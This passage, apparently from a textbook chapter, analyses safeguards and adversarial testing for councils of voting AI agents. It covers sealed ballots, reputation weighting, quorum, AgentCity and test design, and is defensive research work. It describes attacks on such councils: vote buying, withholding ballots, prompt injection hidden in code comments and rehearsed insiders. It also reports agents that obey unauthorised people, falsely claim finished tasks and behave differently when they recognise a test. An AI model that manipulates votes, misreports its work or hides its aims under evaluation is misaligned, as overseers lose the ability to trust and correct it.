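Even a correct count of the ballots can produce a bad decision if the agents copied one another or voted while half the council was offline. Designers address such problems with rules about who votes, when they vote, and how much each vote counts. These rules complement the message filters, training and text defences described earlier. Each rule has a drawback even when nobody attacks.

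| Safeguard | Attack it addresses | What it relies on | Cost when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed ballots | Copying other voters, or voting last with the tally in view | No leaks before the count | An extra step, and lost votes when agents fail to open their ballots |
| Reputation weighting | Unreliable or hostile voters with a poor record | Records that show who was right | Less influence for accurate dissenters |
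| Quorum | A vote held while opponents are away | Members who can attend | Votes that fail because agents are offline |
| Newcomer limits | Duplicate voters who join for one decision | Identities that take time or money to replace | Little say for honest newcomers |
| Delay before execution | Borrowed votes and surprise results | Someone who checks the result and can stop it | Slower decisions |
| Separation of powers | One party proposing, approving and checking its own change | Different parties in control of each office | More steps and more offices to protect |
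| Appeals and human veto | A wrong result that survived the vote | A reviewer with independent access to the facts | Reviewers' time, and a new way to obstruct |

### The deliberative curation protocol, step by step

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases combines most of these safeguards. A non-voting program called the orchestrator moves each proposal from step to step. If the council adopted the protocol, the contractor's change could go through four steps.

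1. *Acceptance without objection.* The change takes effect unless an established agent objects, with a reason, within the set period. Agents that approve everything do no harm here because nobody asks for approval. The step relies on someone reading each proposal in time. If a proposal takes six minutes to read and the nine agents divide the work, they can read 270 in three hours. A contractor who files 300 gets at least 30 through unread.
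2. *Deliberation.* After an objection, reviewers may exchange arguments for a limited time, during which nobody can vote. The orchestrator can set the speaking order and have agents form their own view before they read anyone else's. It can also summarise the debate for latecomers, and Johnson acknowledges that the summary may bias them.
3. *Sealed vote.* Each reviewer i casts a vote vᵢ of +1 (accept), 0 or −1 (reject), which nobody else sees until voting closes. The orchestrator multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight wᵢ and adds the results: V = Σ wᵢvᵢ. In the simulation, a proposal passes if V is at least 0.6 and three or more agents reviewed it. It fails if V is −0.3 or less.
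4. *Arbitration.* If V falls between those limits, a trusted agent or panel makes a binding decision. It judges the process, such as whether the debate was fair and whether anyone coordinated votes. If someone contests the ruling, the proposal stays frozen until a human reviews it.

Suppose three agents with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 vote for release, and two with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 vote against. V is 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1, so the change goes to arbitration despite its three-to-two majority.

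Because V is a sum of weighted votes, fixed limits on V protect less as more agents vote. If 100 reviewers each have a weight of 0.8, a 51–49 split gives V = 1.6, and the proposal passes without arbitration even though the group is almost evenly divided. A council should set the limits as a share of the total weight cast.

Johnson leaves open what happens when too few agents vote. One option he lists is to count missing votes as no objection. The contractor could then win a contested vote by keeping reviewers busy elsewhere.

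### How agents seal a ballot

The orchestrator can seal ballots by withholding them until voting closes, but then everyone has to trust it. Commit-reveal voting removes the need to trust the orchestrator. To vote for the audit (B), an agent combines "B" with a long random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. If the fingerprint were made from the letter alone, anyone could compute the fingerprints of A, B and C and see which one matched. Once all nine agents have committed, each publishes its ballot and random number, and anyone can check them against its fingerprint.

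An attacker can exploit the opening stage by refusing to open a losing ballot. Suppose the quorum is seven opened ballots and the contractor controls three agents. The other six open first, with five against release and one for it. The contractor's agents can see that they would lose five to four, so they keep their ballots sealed. The quorum fails, and if the software ships by default, the contractor wins. The council can prevent this by counting sealed commitments towards the quorum.

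Commit-reveal voting does little to prevent bribery, because an agent can show a buyer its ballot and random number before the count, and the buyer can check them against the published fingerprint.

### How reputation rewards conformity

An agent's reputation score in Johnson's protocol is r = α / (α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. Both counts start at 1, so a new agent scores 0.5. A vote is a success if it matches the final decision, whether or not that decision was right.

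Suppose the council makes 20 decisions and gets 14 right. A security agent that judges all 20 correctly matches the council 14 times and scores (1 + 14) / (2 + 20) = 0.68. Another agent that correctly predicts the majority's vote every time and copies it scores 21 / 22 = 0.95, although it is right only 14 times. If weight equals score, two agents that copy the majority have a combined weight of 1.91, compared with 1.36 for two that always judge correctly.

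Copies of one model gain the same advantage without trying to conform. Suppose five of the nine agents are copies that always give the same answer, the other four answer independently, and every agent is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The five copies decide every vote, so they always match the result. Each of the other four matches the result when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. After 100 votes the scores are about 0.99 and 0.58. The copies now hold 68% of the weight, up from 56% when all agents counted equally, although they are no more accurate than the others.

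The protocol also combines each agent's score r with a measure t of how much other agents trust it, giving w = γr + (1 − γ)t, where γ sets the balance between the two. Trust from members who are themselves trusted raises t. Because t is based largely on how often agents agreed in past reviews, it too can reward conformity.

Johnson tries to stop agents from relying on old reputations by shrinking their success and failure counts while they are inactive, but this leaves the ratio between the counts unchanged. An agent with 99 successes and one failure has a score r of (1 + 99) / (2 + 100) = 0.98, and r is still 0.98 after both counts halve. The formula for w uses r but not the amount of evidence behind it, so an attacker can build a record, wait for months and return with the same r.

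A council can reduce these problems by scoring agents on verified outcomes, such as whether a release deleted records. Many decisions never produce such an outcome, and these should not change the scores.

### What the simulation tested

Johnson simulated 100 agents reviewing 1,000 items, with five reviewers per item and 30 runs per setting. The agents were short scripts, not language models, and each followed one of seven types of behaviour.

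| Type | Moderate adversity | Stress | Scripted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 25% | Votes according to the item's true quality |
| Lazy | 15% | 10% | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10% | 20% | Manipulates votes |
| Broken | 10% | 10% | Fails intermittently |
| Strategic | 10% | 15% | Games the rules without breaking them |
| Sycophant | 10% | 10% | Copies the voter with the highest reputation |
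| Adaptive | 5% | 10% | Builds trust, then exploits it |

The main measure was precision, the share of accepted items that were good.

| Procedure | Moderate adversity | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Without deliberation | 0.825 | 0.803 |
| Without reputation weighting | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Without sealed ballots | 0.744 | 0.721 |
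| One high-reputation agent decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |

Removing the seal reduced precision by 8.2 points under moderate adversity and 8.6 under stress, more than removing any other component did. Johnson concludes that designers should hide votes before adding anything more complex. That is sensible advice because sealing is easy to implement, but the simulation can't show how much it would help language models. The seal stopped scripted sycophants from copying, so the benefit depends on how many of them he included and how closely they copied. In experiments by Ko and colleagues, real models often followed a wrong majority when they could see its answers, which indirectly supports sealing.

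Reputation weighting, rather than sealed ballots, seems to account for nearly all of the protocol's 3.5-point and 6.7-point advantages over majority vote. Without the weighting, and with ballots still sealed, the protocol's precision was almost the same as majority vote's, which suggests that voters in the majority-vote runs couldn't copy one another either. But reputation weighting without sealed ballots did worse than a simple majority, probably because copiers multiplied the influence of whoever had the best record. A council that weights votes by reputation while showing a running tally could therefore do worse than one that gives each agent an equal vote.

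The simulation did not meaningfully test deliberation, because it only made participating agents more accurate and did not have them exchange arguments. This change produced no significant gain. Sanctions and dispute limits were also untested because no agent triggered them. The simulation did not include arbitration or acceptance without objection, so every item went to a vote.

Both scenarios contained hostile agents, so they don't show whether the protocol makes decisions worse when nobody attacks. The replay of human ratings from Community Notes provides some evidence. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol matched the programme's decision 99.5% of the time, and a simple majority matched it 98.0% of the time. On notes with more than 200 ratings, the protocol matched it 95.0% of the time and the majority 98.2%. Weighting can discard useful votes when many independent voters take part.

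### Judging the answer as well as the record

An agent with a good record may have just turned hostile, so the system in *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also checks each agent's current answer before the count. It scores the answer by its agreement with the others and by a small language model's estimate of whether it is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation. The system lowers the weight of weak or suspicious answers, caps the combined influence of agents that share a model, and counts the answers of seven of the ten agents. It updates the agents' records only after it has decided the group's answer.

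Zhang and colleagues made three of the ten agents hostile and tried seven attacks. In some, the attackers agreed on one wrong answer. In others, they behaved well until they had a good reputation, or they changed a single operation in an otherwise honest solution. The researchers also varied the mix of models and which agents were hostile, giving 112 attack conditions on each of three sets of 100 tasks. They compared the system with seven other ways of combining answers. The table shows average scores in per cent, and the best alternative can differ from one column to another.

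| Task | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attack | MiniRep, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

On mathematics, MiniRep led the best alternative by 7.5 points before the attack and by 7.6 points under attack. Both lost about the same amount of accuracy, so MiniRep's lead reflects better answer selection rather than strong resistance to attack. On the other measures, its position against the best alternative improved by one to two points under attack, but this is weak evidence of resistance because Zhang and colleagues report no measure of variation.

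Attacks that start with good behaviour are the most relevant to reputation. In eight tests with these attacks, all on programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. Its winning margins were one to three tasks out of 100.

Zhang and colleagues stored one answer from each agent and applied every counting method to the same answers. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't test how agents might persuade each other in debate. Their system also has to know which agents share a model. They expect a registry to supply this information, but an operator who misreports its model could get around the cap.

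### Separation of powers and AgentCity

Reputation limits an agent's influence within an office, but not what the office can do. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that existing frameworks let each agent plan, carry out and evaluate its own actions. He proposes rules that divide these powers, instead of relying on better alignment of each model.

AgentCity, a design for agent self-government, divides power among three branches. Agents make the working rules, fixed software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. A new rule needs five sponsors. The agents take a straw poll, debate in random order, and then rank every option. At least 60% of them must take part, and each has one vote regardless of reputation. The option that wins the most head-to-head contests becomes the group's choice if it stays within limits the agents can't change. A clerk agent called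 the Codifier then turns the choice into a smart contract, and a program checks the contract's parameters against the approved proposal.

That last check would catch some mismatches between what members approved and what takes effect. However, AgentCity's threat model assumes that its four clerks are trustworthy, including the Codifier and the Speaker, which coordinates debate. These are the offices an attacker would most want to capture. The designers estimate, but haven't measured, that a hidden flaw in a contract's logic would survive review 50% to 70% of the time if the Codifier and the tool that compiles its contracts were both compromised.

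AgentCity's first experiment is planned but has no published results. It would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four levels of governance, from no rules to all three branches, with ten runs at each level. About 15% of the agents would be hostile from the start. At round 100, the researchers would add ten free riders and a coalition of five agents that submits identical rankings. They would also remove 20 agents with high reputations and declare one completed project a failure. The planned attacks also include reputation gaming and denial of service, in which an attacker disables the system by triggering its freezes.

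The designers predict that the system's coalition test will detect at least 80% of coalitions within two rounds of rule-making, because identical rankings stand out. But honest agents can also rank options identically. If 200 agents ranked five proposals at random, about 166 pairs would match on average. In a council of nine ranking three options at random, the average would be six pairs. Agents that share a model would match more often.

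The test is also too small. The designers set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.83%. A detector that works half the time would catch the coalition in at least nine of the ten runs 1.1% of the time, so the system has to catch it in all ten to pass. A detector that catches 90% of coalitions would pass only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that catches 80% would pass 11% of the time. The designers give these probabilities as 80% and 55%.

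Monitors can freeze agents by mistake even when there is no attacker. AgentCity's monitor freezes agents that depart too far from their usual behaviour, with a theoretical false-alarm rate of 2.28%. If it checks each of the 250 tasks in a run once, that rate produces about six mistaken freezes. An attacker could cause many more by provoking alarms. The designers acknowledge that a flood of urgent alerts could overwhelm the human reviewers and halt the whole system.

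For now, the case for separating powers among agents rests mostly on the principle that no party should check its own work. In Vedanta and Kumaraguru's simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under separate branches than under centralised power, so adding branches may not improve conduct.

### Delay, appeals and the human veto

A delay between the vote and its execution gives members time to notice a bad result. The best evidence for this safeguard comes from DAOs. The attack on Beanstalk succeeded partly because the waiting period came before the attacker acquired the votes, not after. A delay only helps if someone checks the result and has the power to stop it.

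In Johnson's protocol, a trusted agent can appeal against an accepted item. A new panel that excludes the original reviewers hears the case, with a higher quorum and a higher threshold for overturning the decision. The agent gains reputation if its appeal succeeds and loses some if it fails. This could work among 100 agents but would hardly work in a council of nine. If five agents reviewed the release, only four can hear the appeal. With an appeal quorum of four, any one of them can block the hearing by staying away. If all nine voted, nobody is left to hear it. A small council needs outside reviewers, preferably ones that don't share its models' blind spots.

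Those reviewers can be bribed too. AgentCity requires its human judges to make deposits that together equal the value of the project they oversee. It calculates that bribing enough judges would cost 67% to 80% of that value and calls such bribery irrational. But the deposits deter bribery only if the bribes cost more than the attacker can steal. If a project worth $100,000 has five judges, each deposits $20,000 and four bribes cost $80,000. An attacker who can take the full $100,000 still gains $20,000.

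### When safeguards conflict

If ballots stay secret after the count, nobody can punish an agent for its vote, and vote buyers find it harder to check that an agent voted as agreed. But the company can't trace who approved a disastrous release, and reputation weighting stops working because it depends on records of how each agent voted. Johnson suggests anonymous ballots that let each agent verify that its own vote counted. This would help with secrecy but wouldn't provide the records needed for reputation weighting. For questions of fact, the council should probably seal ballots during the vote and publish them afterwards, since it needs to learn which agents are reliable. Ballots on who holds an office may be better kept secret permanently.

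A one-day delay gives the council time to catch a malicious release, but it also leaves customers exposed for a day when the release fixes a real security hole. One compromise is to allow emergency pauses but not emergency approvals. Johnson's protocol allows dangerous content to be hidden at once and reviewed later. In AgentCity, one human judge can stop the system, but at least two must agree to restart it. The council could likewise let any member switch off a vulnerable feature while new code waits for the normal vote. This limits what the contractor gains by calling its change urgent. But it also lets a single hostile member halt the service, so the council has to limit how long a pause lasts without wider support.

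A higher quorum makes it harder to hold a vote while opponents are absent, but easier for agents to block a vote by staying away. The table assumes nine agents, each independently offline 10% of the time.

| Quorum | Fewest votes that can pass a proposal | Absences that block a vote | Votes that fail with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 22.5% |
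| 9 | 5 | 1 | 61.3% |

In a council of nine agents that decides by a majority of those present, a quorum of five lets three agents pass a decision, while a quorum of nine lets any member block one by staying away. The council can reduce both problems by requiring five votes in favour, however many agents attend. Three agents then can't pass a release, and opponents can't block a release by staying away if it has five supporters. A high quorum still offers no protection if the software ships by default after a failed vote.

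Johnson's rules bar newcomers from reviewing until they have built a record. If the council enforces this, an attacker's 91 new identities have no votes at first, and the attack takes longer. But established members judge the work newcomers must do to qualify, so a bloc of them could keep honest rivals out indefinitely. In the simulation, a cap on reputation farming spread influence more evenly but lowered precision from 0.838 to 0.826 under moderate adversity. To weaken the incumbents' control, the council could let newcomers qualify by judging past decisions with known outcomes, as long as it also checks who operates each newcomer.

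## How a governance test is designed and what a pass justifies

Every safeguard in the council's procedure leaves some attacks open, and some safeguards weaken others, so the company can't judge the procedure by checking its parts separately. It has to attack the whole system: the nine agents, the secretary that lists the options, the program that counts the votes and the person with the veto. Reid and colleagues, in a report for the Australian government's industry department, also advise testing the system instead of its components. They argue that agents that each pass an evaluation alone can still fail together, and that such failures may take many rounds of interaction to appear.

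### What counts as a failure

The tester starts by writing down what must not happen, precisely enough that two people reading the records would agree on whether it did. Because groups vote for different purposes, the council needs a separate property for each:

- *Facts.* The council does not release a change that deletes customer records.
- *Aims.* The result is the one that the same agents usually reach under the agreed rule when nobody interferes.
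- *Authority.* Nobody gains a vote, an office or a change of rule except through the procedure for granting it.

To check the first property, the tester has to know which changes are sound. One way is to prepare 200 changes, half sound and half with a planted fault that a careful reviewer could find. The test needs the sound ones because a council that rejected everything would pass a test made only of faulty changes.

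The threat model then sets out what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. For the contractor, it might read:

| Part of the threat model | The contractor |
|---|---|
| Wants | The flawed change released tonight, which would earn it $30,000 |
| Knows | The voting rule, the safeguards and the agents' models, but not their private instructions |
| Can do | Submit files, speak and vote through one member, and register new agents at the usual price |
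| Can spend | $10,000 and 200 rehearsals on an imitation of the council |

The threat model should also list what the test leaves out, such as an attacker with the company's administrator password, because a pass is not evidence that the system can withstand those attacks. In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the bank Grupo Santander tested a procedure meant to stop one AI agent from controlling which options people see. Ordinary software draws up the options, the agent scores them, and more software filters the scores and picks a shortlist partly at random. Their threat model assumes the agent knows all the rules and can adapt from run to run, but it leaves out collusion between agents and manipulation of the person who decides. The five attacks they ran were weaker than the threat model allows because each was a fixed script. They left attackers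 that remember earlier runs to future work.

### The council without an attacker

Suppose the council releases 20 of the 100 faulty changes while under attack. That is alarming if it releases only 2 when nobody attacks, but if it normally releases 18, the attacker has done little damage. The tester therefore first runs all 200 changes without an attacker, running each one several times because the same agents can decide the same case differently from one run to the next.

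Groups in Berdoz and colleagues' number game failed more often than not even without an attacker. A tester who ran only attacked games could therefore have blamed the attacker for failures that would have happened anyway. The agents in the baseline games, which have no attacker, also need the exact instructions they will have when deployed, including any warning about hostile members.

The tester should count blocked decisions separately from wrong ones, as Berdoz and colleagues did, and record three more measures.

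| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Faulty changes released and sound changes cancelled |
| Blocked decisions | Votes that produce no binding result by the deadline |
| Detection | Attacked votes that a person or monitor flags before the result takes effect |
| False alarms | Flags on votes that nobody attacked |
| Benign cost | Accuracy, time and money that the safeguards cost when nobody attacks |

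A system can do well on one of these measures by failing on another. No attack succeeded in two of de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's settings, one with a very strict limit on risk and one that demanded an extra disclosure, but the system also blocked every run in both, so nobody could have used it. In Ju and colleagues' attack-free debates, a monitor accused some agent 20.5% of the time. At that rate, a monitor would raise about 41 false alarms in 200 ordinary votes.

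A test can easily overstate how well a system detects attacks. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report that every drop in quality produced a visible warning or a block. Yet 45.3% of attacks on their full system succeeded, and they counted an attack as successful only if it skewed what people saw without triggering a block. They acknowledge that their detection measure relies on the system recognising a drop in quality when one occurs. The council's tester should instead divide the number of attacks caught by the number launched.

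The reviewer who holds the veto needs to be tested too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known bad results into the normal stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewer catches under their usual workload. For past cases with no known answer, they would first give someone ample time to establish the right one. The company can also ask the reviewer to reconstruct from the records how the council reached an earlier decision. A reviewer who can't do this probably couldn't spot a rigged decision either.

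### Attacks alone and in combination

The tester now repeats the 200 votes with an attacker present, using at least one serious attack from each class:

- *Vote manipulation:* pay one member for its vote, or register new agents just before the ballot.
- *Procedural capture:* get the audit left off the list, or replace the approved file after the vote.
- *Rhetorical attack:* send in an insider that has practised on the council's models.
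- *Prompt injection:* hide an instruction to approve the release in the code's comments.

Attacks that fail separately may succeed together. Suppose the council opposes the release by six votes to three. If the contractor either buys one vote or persuades one agent, the release still loses by five to four. If it buys one vote and persuades another agent, the release wins by five to four. The four classes of attack can combine in eleven ways, which is more than most budgets allow testers to try. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one attack disables the safeguard against the other, such as getting the security agent suspended and then making a false argument that only that agent would have caught.

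Tests should also include faults that can occur without an attacker. Reid and colleagues recommend making agents unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting messages and feeding in contradictory tool results, then checking whether the system contains the fault or spreads it. If the council ships a bad release whenever two servers are slow, an attacker can get one shipped just by waiting for a slowdown.

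The tester also has to check that each attack took place. A model told to sabotage a vote may go back to cooperating, or its message may arrive after the ballots close, and either failure would look like successful resistance in the totals. Weak attackers can also make a system look more resistant than it is, as the gap between Ju and colleagues' untrained and trained insiders showed.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

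If the council resists an attack, the company still doesn't know which safeguard stopped it. To find out, testers usually switch off one safeguard, repeat the attacks and compare the results. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz did this with tasks in fraud detection, payments monitoring and business reviews.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards on | 45.3% | 1.1% |
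| No limit on the spread of scores | 49.3% | 3.3% |
| No rule requiring varied options | 57.3% | 0% |
| Random draw revealed to the agent early | 45.3% | 3.3% |
| No checks on how options are presented | 48.0% | 4.4% |

Removing the variety rule made the largest difference, but even that result is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 75 attacked runs per version, one for each combination of fifteen tasks and five attacks. If that count is right, attacks succeeded in 34 runs with all safeguards on and in 43 without the variety rule. If the runs were independent and the rule made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say they ran too few trials for stable estimates, and they give no confidence intervals.

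The five attacks also had very different success rates, which the averages don't show. The agent's attempts to influence the order of the options never worked. When it inflated its favourite's scores, it succeeded in 83.3% of runs across all versions, and the system blocked the other 16.7%, so the attack worked in every run that wasn't blocked. The full system, which limits the spread of scores, blocked nothing in the fraud and payments tasks, so the attack must have worked every time there. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that removing this limit made the system more sensitive to inflated scores. Their figures don't support that for these tasks, because the attack already succeeded every time with the limit in place.

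An average success rate of 45.3% badly understates the danger, because a real attacker would choose the method that always works. The council's tester should report each attack's success rate and judge the council by the highest.

Removing safeguards one at a time can also make useful ones look worthless. Suppose the council records a fingerprint of the approved file and also has someone compare the file with the approved version just before release. Either measure would stop the contractor from swapping the file, so removing only one changes nothing, and a careless tester might recommend dropping both. To avoid this, the tester can also add each safeguard by itself to a council that has none.

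### The pass mark and what it proves

The company should fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before it sees any results. It might require that no attack gets a faulty change released in 60 attempts, that the council blocks no more than 5% of decisions, and that false alarms stay below 2%.

Suppose all 60 attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

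(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If the true rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one breach. The clean record is therefore compatible with an attack that works about once in 20 attempts.

Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The last column of the table shows this probability if the true rate equals the upper bound.

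| Attempts without a breach | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

A pass mark that allows no breaches can also fail a good council. A council with a true breach rate of 1% would get through 60 attempts without a breach only 55% of the time. If the company instead runs 93 attempts and allows one breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is still about 5%, and the same council passes 76% of the time.

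The company can't switch between these two pass marks after seeing the results. Suppose it plans 60 attempts, sees one breach and then runs 33 more to try to meet the second pass mark. Allowing this raises the chance that a council with a 5% breach rate passes from 4.6% to 7.3%. Each further extension of this kind raises it again.

These calculations also fail if the attempts aren't independent. If a hidden instruction either always works on a given model or never does, sending it 60 times gives little more information than sending it once. The tester needs many different hidden instructions, and the upper bound then applies only to attacks like the ones sampled.

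### Attackers who learn

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success, because it uses each failure to choose its next attempt. Suppose the council has one exploitable flaw in one of 200 places. An attacker who guesses at random and forgets its earlier guesses has a 0.5% chance each time, and would find nothing in 60 attempts 74% of the time. An attacker who crosses off each place it has tried is certain to find the flaw within 200 attempts. If the council's replies let it rule out half the remaining places each time, it can locate the flaw within eight replies.

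The council is equally flawed in all three cases, so the 0.5% rate depends as much on the attacker as on the council. A tester who measured that rate with random guesses and passed the council would know very little about how it performs against an attacker who keeps notes.

One response is to count campaigns instead of single attempts. The company gives a team the knowledge and budget specified in the threat model, plus a week to adapt, and records whether the team ever succeeds. If five independent teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of comparable teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 teams, all of them failing, and few companies could afford that many. A campaign is still worth running, because a skilled team is more likely to find a flaw that the company can repair. If the team fails, the company should report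 what the team knew, how long it worked and what it tried, but should not claim that the probability of attack is low.

### Kinds of validation

No single method covers the counting program, the agents' judgement and the behaviour of real attackers.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A property holds in every case that meets the assumptions | Whether the real system meets them |
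| Simulation with scripted agents | How the rules interact over thousands of runs | How language models respond to what they read |
| Trials with real models | How certain models respond to certain attacks | Other models, other attacks and real working conditions |
| Live exercise | That a flaw exists in a working system | How often it would cause harm |
| Limited deployment | How the council handles real proposals and users | How it would fare when an attacker had more to gain |

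A *formal proof* could show that the counting program never approves a change with fewer than five valid ballots, whatever anyone submits. It would not show that the five agents had good reasons for their votes. A company should use proofs for tasks with exact rules, such as counting votes and checking permissions. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz specify their rules formally but have only experimental evidence that the system follows them.

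*Scripted simulations* are a good way to expose bad rules with few resources, as Johnson's did with reputation weighting that lacked sealed ballots. They can't show that a voter is gullible unless the script's author made the voter gullible.

Trials with real models can reveal such gullibility, but the limits on the attacker still affect what a result shows. Berdoz and colleagues' hostile agents could not forge identities, suppress messages or tell different members different things. One attacker was still enough to make agreement collapse, which is a stronger finding because of these limits. If the group had resisted, the same limits would have made that result less convincing.

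In a *live exercise*, people attack a working system without a script. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks in February 2026 probing agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and lasting memory, and could run commands on their own machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, including cases where agents obeyed people who had no authority over them or passed unsafe practices to one another.

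In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so, with the researcher's approval, it reset its whole email setup and lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. A tester of the council should therefore check which software shipped and who can now vote, and not rely on the agents' account.

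Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. They also did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, which is not meant for agents that serve several users. Some of the breaches might not happen in a more careful setup, and none of the reported cases shows how agents would behave in a formal vote.

In *limited deployment*, the council makes real but small decisions. This can expose ordinary problems that no tester thought of, such as a supplier whose files the agents misread. But a month without incident is only weak evidence that the council can resist attack, because the contractor has no reason to reveal its best method over something as minor as a help page.

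Reid and colleagues advise testing in increasingly realistic settings, starting in a closed environment with few agents and limited powers. They warn that a wide gap remains between what current tests measure and what happens in deployment. Agents adapt to one another, the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes.

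The gap is wider when other organisations run some of the agents, because the company can't inspect or copy them. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree to compulsory joint tests in a shared environment. A company without such an agreement can build imitations of the outside agents, but its results depend on how well it guessed their design.

### Who writes and scores the attacks

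Designers tend to attack a system where they expect it to be weak, and AgentCity's designers admit that they wrote its planned attacks themselves. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, testing their own design, ran no attack in which the agent leaves out options, because software rather than the agent draws up the list. That is a good reason to expect such an attack to fail, but a tester who doubted the design might have looked for a way to influence that software.

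Independent testers are a partial remedy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which recommends that third-party evaluators check whether agents meet the criteria for deployment, in changing environments that resemble real use. For the council, independence should mean that the testers choose their own attacks and are paid the same whether or not the council passes. They also need access to more than the final votes, which might not reveal a captured secretary.

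A language model that judges the results may also lack independence from the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that it can make the same errors as the agents or agree with them too readily. If the judge and the nine agents all overlook the same planted fault, the judge will mark the decision as correct. The tester can prevent this by scoring planted faults in ordinary code and having people check a sample of the other results.

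### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. *The Singapore Consensus* calls this evaluation awareness and treats it as one of the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult. It warns that a model that can tell it is being tested may understate its harmful capabilities or hide that its aims differ from its developers'.

The council could pass the test when it should fail, for two reasons. A member that would take a bribe in service might refuse one in a test. An honest member might check every line of a change from "Test Company Ltd" but skim a routine change after reviewing dozens that day.

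The tester can measure part of this effect by running the same attacks in two forms. One looks artificial, with invented company names and tidy files, and the other copies the format and clutter of the council's real work. If the council releases faulty changes in 2% of the artificial cases and 12% of the realistic ones, only the second figure is a plausible estimate of how often it would do so in service. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the agents may have recognised both sets as tests, or neither set.

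The tester can also ask copies of the agents to sort test files from real ones. If the copies do no better than guessing, the files probably contain no obvious clue, although a model could guess badly on purpose to hide its ability. Better still, the company can mix planted cases into the council's real work, as Reid and colleagues suggest for human reviewers. It then needs a reliable way to block planted cases between the vote and the release, or a successful test attack would release a real fault.

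### Changes after the test

A pass applies to a particular combination of models, instructions, tools, members and rules. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides evidence from markets of how strongly results depend on that combination. Four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of rules, while the value of the goods, the sellers' costs and the payoff instructions stayed the same. If the right pairs had traded, their combined gain would have been 120 units per period.

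When agents submitted sealed offers and a central program matched them, they achieved 88.6% of the possible gain. When the experiment paired them at random and each side made one offer, they achieved 56.4%. The best choice of model also depended on the rules.

| Share of the possible gain achieved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, matched by a program | 100.0% | 63.8% |
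| Agents act in turn on open offers | 35.2% | 81.4% |
| Random pairs, one offer each | 81.0% | 33.2% |

A company that had tested both models only with sealed offers would have chosen Gemini, and might then have used it in the market where it did worst. The markets had no attacker, and their rules differed from each other more than two voting rules with different quorums do. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a small change to the council's rules would matter. But the worked votes showed that a different quorum or order of voting can change the winner even when every ranking stays the same.

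The council should therefore repeat the test after any change to its voting rule, members, instructions or tools, and whenever a supplier updates a model. A supplier may update a model without changing its name, so the company should also rerun a small set of cases on a schedule and investigate if the results shift.

A test needs new attacks as well as old ones. The companion report to *The Singapore Consensus* cites work by the US standards agency NIST, which found that defences robust against known attacks can remain vulnerable to new ones. The report therefore recommends attacking agents continuously as their capabilities change. Repeating the council's old attacks is still useful because it shows whether a change has reopened a flaw the company had fixed.

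### How much authority a pass can justify

How much evidence the company needs before giving the council power depends on what the council could do with that power and how quickly the company could take it back. An affordable test may therefore be enough to justify giving the council limited power that the company can quickly revoke.

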